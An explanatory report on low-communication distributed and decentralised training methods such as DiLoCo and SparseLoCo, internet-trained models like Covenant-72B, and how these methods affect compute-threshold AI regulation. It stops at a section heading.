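# Distributed training and cheap post-training: what smaller groups can build, and how compute-based AI oversight is affected

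## How a model is trained and why regulators count compute

Distributed training means training one artificial-intelligence model on machines in several distant data centres rather than at the usual single site. Post-training means adapting an existing model, often for far less than it cost to make. With either method, a university, a mid-sized company or a network of volunteers may be able to shape a capable model without the budget of a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that build the strongest models.

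Both also affect how governments oversee AI. Some laws select models for scrutiny based on the amount of computation, or compute, used to train them. This is a form of compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and computation that go into it. It is based on the observation that strong models have so far required an enormous amount of computation, done in very large and conspicuous buildings.

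### Parameters, tokens and gradients

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, organized in a fixed arrangement of layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in repeated steps. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, often millions of tokens at once, and measures how far the predictions were from the tokens that came next. This error is called the loss. The computer then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Together, these values form the gradient. The computer moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts the next batch.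 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through roughly 235,000 such steps.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Post-training is all training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

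### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Running nonstop at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

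For a whole training run, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how a model's loss falls as its size, data and compute grow.

The 6 comes from counting what happens at one parameter when one token passes through. On the way forward, the parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result joins a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. On the way back, the same parameter takes part in two calculations of that kind: one finds how the loss depends on the parameter itself, and the other passes the error signal down to the layer below. That adds 4. (Running a finished model without training it needs only the forward pass, so it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per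 token.)

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Ten thousand A100s running at 30% of their top speed, a rate Epoch AI assumes in its own estimates, would need about 74 days.

N is the easiest term to get wrong, because many large models hold several blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the parameters used for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters but uses 288 billion for any one token, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the active count, and using the total count instead would make the estimate about seven times too high.

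The formula also omits most of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. The omitted compute grows with the length of the passage. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left it out because it is small when the number of tokens in the passage is well below twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. By that paper's formula, including it for a model 12,000 wide would add under 6% to the count with passages of 8,000 tokens and double the count with passages of 144,000 tokens.

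Researchers also disagree about whether to count the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that two prominent scaling studies chose differently. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted scaling exponent varies between 0.065 and 0.074 depending on the formula for compute. These differences are a problem for anyone extrapolating a curve, but they hardly matter for a legal limit set at a power of ten unless a model is close to that limit.

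A bigger problem is that there is no agreed standard for which computation to include. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run, without earlier test runs or later enhancements. Heim and Koessler defended this practice in 2024 because measuring again after every modification would have been a heavy burden and would have changed the total little. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest share they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. So even in 2024, a little well-used compute could add a lot of capability. The 1% figure is also dated. By October 2025, Epoch AI expected much of the compute in a very large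 future run to go to reinforcement learning and to generating synthetic training data.

### Why the chips sit together

One A100 would need about 2,000 years for the hypothetical run, so developers have to split the work across many chips. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Because each group processes different text, it computes a different gradient. The groups then exchange gradients and apply the average, so the copies are identical again when the next step starts.

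If the copies skip the exchange, their parameters diverge. A gradient is calculated for one particular setting of the parameters, so it is a poor guide for updating a copy whose parameters are different.

Keeping chips in agreement at every training step takes a lot of time over a slow connection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which the chips take 4 seconds to process a batch. If the exchange that follows takes 1 second, the chips are idle 20% of the time. If the exchange runs over the public internet and takes 60 seconds, they do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

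For a large model on a home connection, sharing the gradient would take much longer than 60 seconds. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so each copy of the invented model has to share 100 billion numbers at every step. At 32 bits per number and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending them once takes nearly 15 hours. Using a similar calculation, Epoch AI estimated that the full training run for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years.

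Chips are also kept close together because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The invented model's parameters take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The chips in a group therefore split a single copy of the model, either by layers or by dividing the matrix multiplications inside each layer, and exchange intermediate results many times within one step. This requires specialised high-speed links, which is why large training runs developed inside single data centres. Newer low-communication methods let distant copies of the model exchange far less data, and they are the main reason people now doubt that large runs need a single data centre.

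### The case for governing compute

Governments can find and inspect large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to argue that compute, one of the three technical inputs to AI development alongside data and algorithms, is both central to the strongest models and unusually easy to govern.

Part of the evidence that compute matters is that developers kept paying for more of it. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Cheaper chips only partly explain that growth; companies also kept buying bigger clusters because the results kept improving. Scaling laws describe this improvement mathematically. A model's loss falls smoothly as compute increases, roughly following a power law, though performance on a particular task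 is less regular and can jump.

The claim that compute is governable rests on four properties.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power supply.

Compute is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A published algorithm is much harder to withhold, as the US government learned when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

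An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs (the main type of AI chip). The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

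They argue that governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules against reckless developers. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

Detectability depends on the most conditions. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and most AI compute goes to serving users of finished models. To learn about training, an authority needs reports from the owners, which raises privacy problems. Sastry and colleagues also concede, in a footnote, that training spread across many data centres or lower-quality chips might undermine detectability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives this concern more prominence. It calls physical detectability "the foundational premise of compute governance" and treats its possible erosion within a decade as the strongest sceptical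 position in the literature.

### What a threshold is for

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the invented model's pretraining would fall below it.

Heim and Koessler regard a compute threshold as an "initial filter". It is convenient because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. It also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At their optimistic 2024 rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in chip time, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. In their view, a model that exceeds the threshold should face notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should largely decide which safeguards it needs.

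They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Regulators use that threshold to identify which platforms to examine, though reaching it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

This kind of filter can work even if compute is only loosely related to danger, but there must be some relationship. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the last depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

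### Distributed and decentralised training

The terms for training outside a single data centre are confusing. "Distributed training" used to mean any training on more than one GPU, which is now how every large model is trained. Kryś and colleagues propose a distinction based on who is in charge.

They use "distributed training" to mean training across several distant pools of compute, coordinated by one organisation. Organisations usually do this because a single site may be unable to supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between them. Decentralised training uses machines contributed by a community, without a central coordinator. Its supporters want to pool enough compute to offer an alternative to the largest technology companies. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a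 model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on GPUs on different continents.

Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had met the strict definition of decentralised by 2025, and INTELLECT-1 had a company behind it. The term is more useful if it covers any run in which many independent parties contribute machines over the internet, with or without an organiser. For oversight, ownership matters more than distance. A company that links five of its own data centres still has a legal address and a power contract at each site, whereas a network of several hundred contributors may have nobody who could obey an order to stop.

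Many sources use the two words interchangeably. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 23-site run as "decentralized" even though the sites would all be one company's data centres, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses the word for AI laboratories training across multiple data centres. Claims that decentralised training is close to the frontier, or far behind it, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who owned the machines.

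### Three separate questions

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for an effective training threshold: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Regulators must first decide which computation belongs in the total, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model is below the threshold. Whether new training methods weaken oversight therefore depends on what the law counts, what an authority can detect, and whether compute still indicates capability and risk.

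The amount of compute the law counts does not determine whether anyone will notice a training run or how dangerous the model will be. Suppose a company downloads the invented model and spends another 5 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning, using machines in six countries. If the law counts only the new work, the total is 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it counts everything since pretraining began, the total is 6.5 × 10^24. Under either rule, whether anyone notices the run depends on the machines and the traffic between them. The finished model might also be better at finding software flaws than another trained with ten times the compute, so a regulator could count every operation correctly, watch the whole run, and still let the more dangerous model through.

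## How distant machines can train one model

The estimate of 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections counts only the time spent moving data. Epoch AI assumed ordinary data parallelism with 32-bit gradient values. Each participant sends its own values and receives the combined ones, so one exchange moves 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, that takes a little over 8 days. Over the run's roughly 235,000 steps, the exchanges would take more than 5,000 years.

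By the same arithmetic, participants willing to wait ten minutes per step could train a model of about 600 million parameters at most.

Faster chips would not change either figure. Exchanging data less often, sending fewer or shorter numbers, or computing while the data is on its way would help, and researchers have done all three. Some have also split the model so that no participant has to hold all of it.

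### Exchanging less often

Conventional training is a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In local SGD, each machine trains alone for a number of steps, then the machines average their parameters and continue from the average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov. Researchers later used it for federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sharing their data.

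Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the approach to language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. Their setting has several workers joined by slow links, and each worker may be a whole cluster with fast connections inside it. Training goes in rounds:

1. Every worker starts from an identical copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).
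3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients. Only this step needs the slow links.
5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the starting parameters. Every worker copies the result, and the next round begins.

In symbols, for M workers:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

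θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here θ is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round, θₘ is worker m's set after its H steps, Δₘ is that worker's pseudo-gradient, Δ is the average of the pseudo-gradients, and θ′ is the new shared set. Δₘ is the old parameters minus the new ones because a gradient points towards higher loss and an optimiser moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 on one worker and 0.96 on another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.93, the average of the two new values, which is the result plain local SGD would use. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so if the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it lands below 0.93. When Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging instead,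 the model learned poorly.

DiLoCo limits the harm from letting the copies diverge, because the pseudo-gradients all start from the same point and the workers return to one shared copy after each round. But there is little theory to explain why it works. Charles and colleagues point out that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so only experiments can show whether averaging the results of several long, separate stretches of training produces a useful model.

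In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with a 150-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 ordinary steps and trained it for 64,000 more on eight workers. The workers exchanged data once every 500 steps, 128 times in all. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). A conventional run with the same compute and data, exchanging gradients at every step, reached 15.30. Another conventional run reached 14.72 by making eight times as many updates one after another, but it took eight times as long.

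Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The workers also did about as well when each had a different kind of text as when the researchers shuffled the data evenly. This was surprising, because workers with different data should pull the model in different directions.

The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, though, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 1,600 times as many. Even if an interval of 500 steps worked at that size, it would only reduce the 5,000 years to about ten.

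### Sending fewer and shorter numbers

The simplest way to shrink a message is quantisation, which rounds each value to one of a few levels so that it fits in fewer bits. Using 8 bits per value instead of 32 allows 256 levels and cuts the data by a factor of 4, while using 4 bits allows 16 levels and cuts it by a factor of 8.

Sparsification goes further by leaving out most of the values. In top-k sparsification, a worker sends only the k largest entries of its pseudo-gradient, along with their positions. This works because a few parameters often account for much of the useful change. But on its own, it would ignore any parameter that moves steadily in steps too small to be sent. Error feedback fixes this by having the worker store whatever it didn't send and add it to the next round's values.

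SparseLoCo combines all of these with DiLoCo's long local runs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each worker r does the following:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ′ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

The first line is the pseudo-gradient again, where θ is the shared parameters at the start of the round and θᵣ is worker r's parameters after H local steps. In the second line, eᵣ is the worker's store of unsent values from earlier rounds, and β is a decay factor that shrinks the store slightly each round. Top-k keeps the k largest entries of the sum, Q rounds them to a few bits, and sᵣ is what the worker sends. The third line puts everything the message left out, including the rounding error, into the new store eᵣ′.

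All the workers then make the same update:

θ′ = θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

R is the number of workers whose messages count in that round, and α is the outer learning rate, which sets how far to move. Lidin and colleagues used H = 30 and β = 0.95. They kept α at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled late in training.

If a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.30 in a round where only larger values are sent, a worker using error feedback stores the 0.30 for later. If the next round produces another 0.30, the total is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.585, which may now be large enough to send. Stored values shrink by 5% each round and halve in about 14 rounds, so Lidin and colleagues are slightly generous in describing this as sparsification "without information loss".

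The method divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each, so 72 billion values become 1.125 billion. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the 4,096 in its block. The whole message is therefore 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. Sending every value at 32 bits would take 288 gigabytes, about 146 times as much.

| What each worker sends for a 72-billion-parameter model | Size | Upload time at 60 megabits per second |
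|---|---|---|
| Every value at 32 bits | 288 GB | 10.7 hours |
| Every value at 8 bits | 72 GB | 2.7 hours |
| Every value at 4 bits | 36 GB | 80 minutes |
| 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits plus a 12-bit position | 2 GB | 4.4 minutes |

Positions take up most of the final message. A more compact encoding could in theory store each one in about 7.4 bits instead of 12, but Lidin and colleagues found that the savings didn't justify the extra processing.

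Because the workers also exchange data only once every 30 steps, each one uploads over 4,000 times less than if it sent a full gradient every step. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, that saving would cut communication time from 5,000 years to a little over one.

That figure leaves out the data each worker must download, which can be substantial. Ordinary gradient values are easy to add up in transit, so a worker's download hardly grows as more workers join. SparseLoCo workers each choose different positions, and in Lidin and colleagues' system every worker downloads every other worker's message. Each worker's download is about 37 gigabytes per round with 20 workers and would reach 288 gigabytes, the size of one uncompressed pseudo-gradient, with 147. A much larger network would need another way to combine the messages.

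Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second and downloads to 500. That average is hard to reconcile with the size of the messages, since a 2-gigabyte upload alone would take about 143 seconds at the upload limit.

Compressing to two bits per value does not always work. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, compressed the pseudo-gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model at Google. With 4 bits, the loss on held-out text rose by a negligible 0.09%. With 2 bits, it rose by 32%, and the model could no longer do most of the image tasks. SparseLoCo probably succeeded at 2 bits because it uses error feedback, which allows rounding errors to cancel over later rounds. The Google team describes no such step. But the two experiments differ in many other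 ways, and neither group isolated the effect of error feedback.

DeMo, or decoupled momentum, is a related method from the company Nous Research. Workers send their larger updates first and let the smaller ones build up until they are large enough to send, much as in error feedback. Unlike in DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, workers communicate after every training step, so DeMo reduces the data sent only by making each message smaller. Nous Research used it for a 40-billion-parameter model.

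### Computing while the data travels

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent but not the peak traffic. The link is idle for 499 steps, and then the whole pseudo-gradient has to cross it at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way to spread out the traffic. Workers divide the model into fragments and synchronise each one at a different time. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result when it arrives a few steps later.

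A 5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per value takes up 10 gigabytes. Under DiLoCo with an interval of 24 steps, a worker sends all 10 gigabytes at once after the 24th step. If the model is split into 24 equal fragments, the worker instead sends one fragment of about 0.4 gigabytes after every step. The chips can keep working without a pause as long as each fragment arrives within the next two steps. Each fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives, but in the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, short delays did little harm. Reinforcement learning also tolerates delay, since machines can generate attempts with a model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI estimates that these methods, combined with quantising to 4 bits, reduce communication about a hundredfold.

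Streaming still requires the workers to stay synchronized, so if one cluster breaks down, the others have to wait. This is a serious problem for very large runs. If each chip failed once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds.

Decoupled DiLoCo, designed by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, removes the need for clusters, or learners, to wait for one another. Each learner trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready, and needs only one to proceed. It averages what it collects, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, then takes the outer step and sends the fragment back. A learner that has stalled misses the round and catches up later.

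The Google team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of faster and slower chips. When the syncer proceeded as soon as one learner reported, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Letting the syncer wait a little longer, but only while the learners still had computing to do, brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the project's announcement, reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. When hardware fails frequently, 88% of machine time goes to useful training, compared with 27%. Average benchmark accuracy is slightly lower, at 64.1% compared with 64.4%.

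The bandwidth figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, with one second of computing per step and chips busy 95% of the time. The figure of 0.84 gigabits per second depends on 4-bit compression. At 16 bits the simulated requirement is 3.3 gigabits per second, so the method itself reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 60, and compression accounts for the rest of the reduction. Even for this fairly small model, 0.84 gigabits per second is 14 times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example. Decoupled DiLoCo makes it practical to link data centres over their existing connections, but that doesn't mean people's homes can be linked the same way.

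The failure comparison is also a simulation, and its baseline is weak. The 27% is for a data-parallel system that halts whenever a chip fails. Engineers already have "elastic" systems that drop the broken machines and continue with the rest, and the same simulation gives those 58%. Both figures assume 1.2 million chips, far more than the team physically used. With 150,000 chips, the elastic system reaches 88% and Decoupled DiLoCo 98%. Decoupled DiLoCo does better in all these cases, but its advantage is large only at sizes that no small group will reach.

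The accuracy result comes from actual training runs on versions of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model family, in which the researchers simulated breakdowns by discarding part of the work. The gap between Decoupled DiLoCo and the conventional method was small at every model size they compared. At the largest size, 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the conventional method.

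The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States: the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre, while conventional data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. They report only speed for this run, so the evidence on quality comes from the smaller models.

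For groups that cannot reserve a fixed set of machines, the most useful result may be that temporary machines can speed up training. The team started with four learners and let up to twelve more join temporarily, as if borrowing computers that were free at night. New learners copied the current model from another learner while the rest kept training. With total computation held constant, training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for an elastic data-parallel system, and the models were about equally good.

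### Splitting the model between machines

All the methods so far require each worker to hold a complete copy of the model. This excludes most home computers, however little data they would have to send. The parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training also needs memory for optimiser data. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs.

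The alternative is to give each machine only some of the layers. The first machine runs a passage through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next machine. Error signals then travel back through the same machines. Large data centres already use this method, called pipeline parallelism. SWARM, a method from 2023, extends it to unreliable machines on slow connections. If one machine drops out, the others route their work around it.

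Machines that split a model's layers between them have to communicate constantly, instead of once every few hundred steps. This can work on a slow network because widening the model increases computation faster than traffic. The activations for one token are a single row of numbers as long as the model's width, so doubling the width doubles the traffic. A layer multiplies that row by a matrix whose height and width both grow, so doubling the model's width quadruples the arithmetic. In a wider model, the machines therefore spend more time computing for each byte they send. Epoch AI reports that SWARM's developers call this the square-cube law.

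For a model with a width of 8,192, a passage of 2,048 tokens produces about 34 megabytes of activations at 16 bits. At 60 megabits per second, a machine takes 4.5 seconds to send them to the next machine, and sending the error signals back takes just as long. A training run of a trillion tokens has nearly 500 million such passages, so training would be very slow even with many pipelines running in parallel.

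Protocol Models, from the company Pluralis Research, address this problem by shrinking the activations. The method restricts each layer's output to a small subspace, so a much shorter list of numbers can describe it. One machine sends the short list, and the next reconstructs the full row. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to 100 times, which would cut the 4.5 seconds to about 0.05. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and a 7.5-billion-parameter one through a network of volunteers.

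Other groups have divided the work differently. In a model made up of experts, each machine can hold one or a few of them. Machines can also split a long passage of text between them, but they then have to exchange information whenever the model relates one part to another.

### What the savings cost in compute

Low-communication training tends to produce a worse model than ordinary training does with the same amount of computation. Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes with both conventional training and DiLoCo, a low-communication method that synchronised every 30 steps in these runs, and tuned each separately. With eight workers and 35 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of conventional training. The gap narrowed with every increase in size and was 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. With two workers, DiLoCo did slightly better than conventional training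 at that size, and it also did better in further runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing even a 1% gap takes substantially more compute. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a run needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same loss. It then extends the trend to 10,000 workers and gets a factor of 6, apparently by assuming that every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Getting from one to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. A network of that size would then need 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match a data-centre run of 10^25.

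Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. It may be too pessimistic for large models. In Charles and colleagues' conventional runs, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss from 2.460 to 2.326. At that rate, the eight-worker model's loss of 2.351 is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.3, not 1.5. If the gap keeps narrowing as models grow, the penalty might be smaller still at the size of DeepSeek-V3.

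However, 10,000 is more than a thousand times the number of workers in that study, and there are signs of diminishing returns with far fewer workers. In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues gave each worker a fixed amount of training, so adding workers also added compute. Going from eight workers to 64 used eight times as much compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and may have had little left to learn, but this is still a very small improvement for that much extra compute.

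Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that one cause is that the workers' pseudo-gradients are almost perpendicular, so they largely fail to reinforce one another when averaged. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each of them. With 16 workers, the model moves a quarter as far per round as any single worker did, and with 10,000 it would move a hundredth as far. The Google team's remedy is to average the directions and lengths separately, then give the combined direction the average length. With 16 workers, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6. Eight workers reached 37.6 on the same amount of data, so the remedy recovered only part of the loss.

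A batch can also be divided only so finely. If 10,000 workers shared DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300 tokens, or three passages of 2,048. A worker training for many steps on such small samples would follow a very erratic path. Larger batches would help. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates them better than conventional training does, but they tested this with at most eight workers.

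These penalties probably matter less to a company linking a few data centres than to a volunteer network. Each data centre counts as one worker however many chips it has, so a company with eight sites is within the range researchers have measured.

### Which combinations remain untested

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the size of training runs over the internet soon, because developers have used only a few of the available techniques. It starts from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model whose developers used DiLoCo and 8-bit values. Halving the bits per value and sending only a quarter of the values would cut the data sent by a factor of 8, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. Since larger models need more training data, such a run could use about 64 times more compute. Streaming could double the model size again.

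This argument is reasonable, but the factor of 8 leaves out the data needed to send positions. When a worker sends only the largest quarter of its values, recording their positions takes at least 0.8 bits per parameter, nearly as much as the values themselves. The saving is then about a factor of 4.4, not 8, and the increase in compute is about a factor of 20, not 64. Workers could avoid sending positions by agreeing on random ones in advance, but then they couldn't pick the most important values.

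Epoch AI also acknowledges that many of the techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination, and expects some to fail. SparseLoCo has worked for a 72-billion-parameter model, with at most 20 workers contributing to each round. Google has run Decoupled DiLoCo on its own machines, with up to 16 learners and models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its reported tests of 4-bit compression used a 2-billion-parameter model. Researchers have tried sending a single bit per value, but not on large models.

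The hardest case is a large network of home computers. Each has too little memory to hold a whole model, so several would need to split one between them, as Pluralis does. Each also adds little computing power, so the network would need a very large number of computers, divided into many groups that each hold one copy of the model and exchange compressed pseudo-gradients. Epoch AI describes no run that combines SparseLoCo's compression with a model split across home computers, and none that keeps thousands of copies synchronised.

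## What has been trained over the internet and how far it is from the frontier

Four companies have used low-communication methods for long pretraining runs over the internet, and others have run shorter tests. The largest long run is Covenant-72B, which the startup Covenant AI announced in March 2026. In the table, training compute is estimated as 6ND except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%.

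| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100 GPUs | MMLU 32.7 |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | MMLU 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, with no approval needed | MMLU 67.1 |
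| Pluralis-8B, May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines that met set requirements, plus the company's own | Final training loss 2.41 |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One company, with 48 rented GPUs | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | The company and outside contributors | Test of new software |

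More compute did not always produce a better model. Nous Research trained Consilience with nearly five times as much compute as Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-1, but Consilience scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Its training data may partly explain this, since it included computer code and text in many languages, which help little on English exam questions. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model trained with a similar amount of compute, so INTELLECT-1 performed roughly as well as its compute would suggest.

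### Covenant-72B

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without asking the company. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by their blockchain identities. An identity can change owners, so the true number may be higher.

Far fewer took part at any one time. The system used at most 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. With eight B200 GPUs per participant, the average comes to about 135 chips, which one company could rent in a single data centre.

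In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. Their chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1. (These percentages measure only how long the chips were busy, not how close they came to their top speed.)

At the stated connection speeds, the upload alone would take longer than those 70 seconds, and downloading the other 19 participants' messages would take about ten minutes. If participants finished uploading before they started downloading, their chips would be computing only 62% of the time. Either the connections were faster than stated or much of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds, so the 94.5% figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

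The run also had fewer participants than its developers had planned for. Partway through, they saw that reaching their target number of tokens would take more steps than expected, so they stopped lowering the learning rate and held it constant for 13,500 steps before continuing. Developers who train on an open network have to make adjustments like this because, unlike a company with its own cluster, they don't know in advance how many chips they will have.

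### How Gauntlet scores strangers' work

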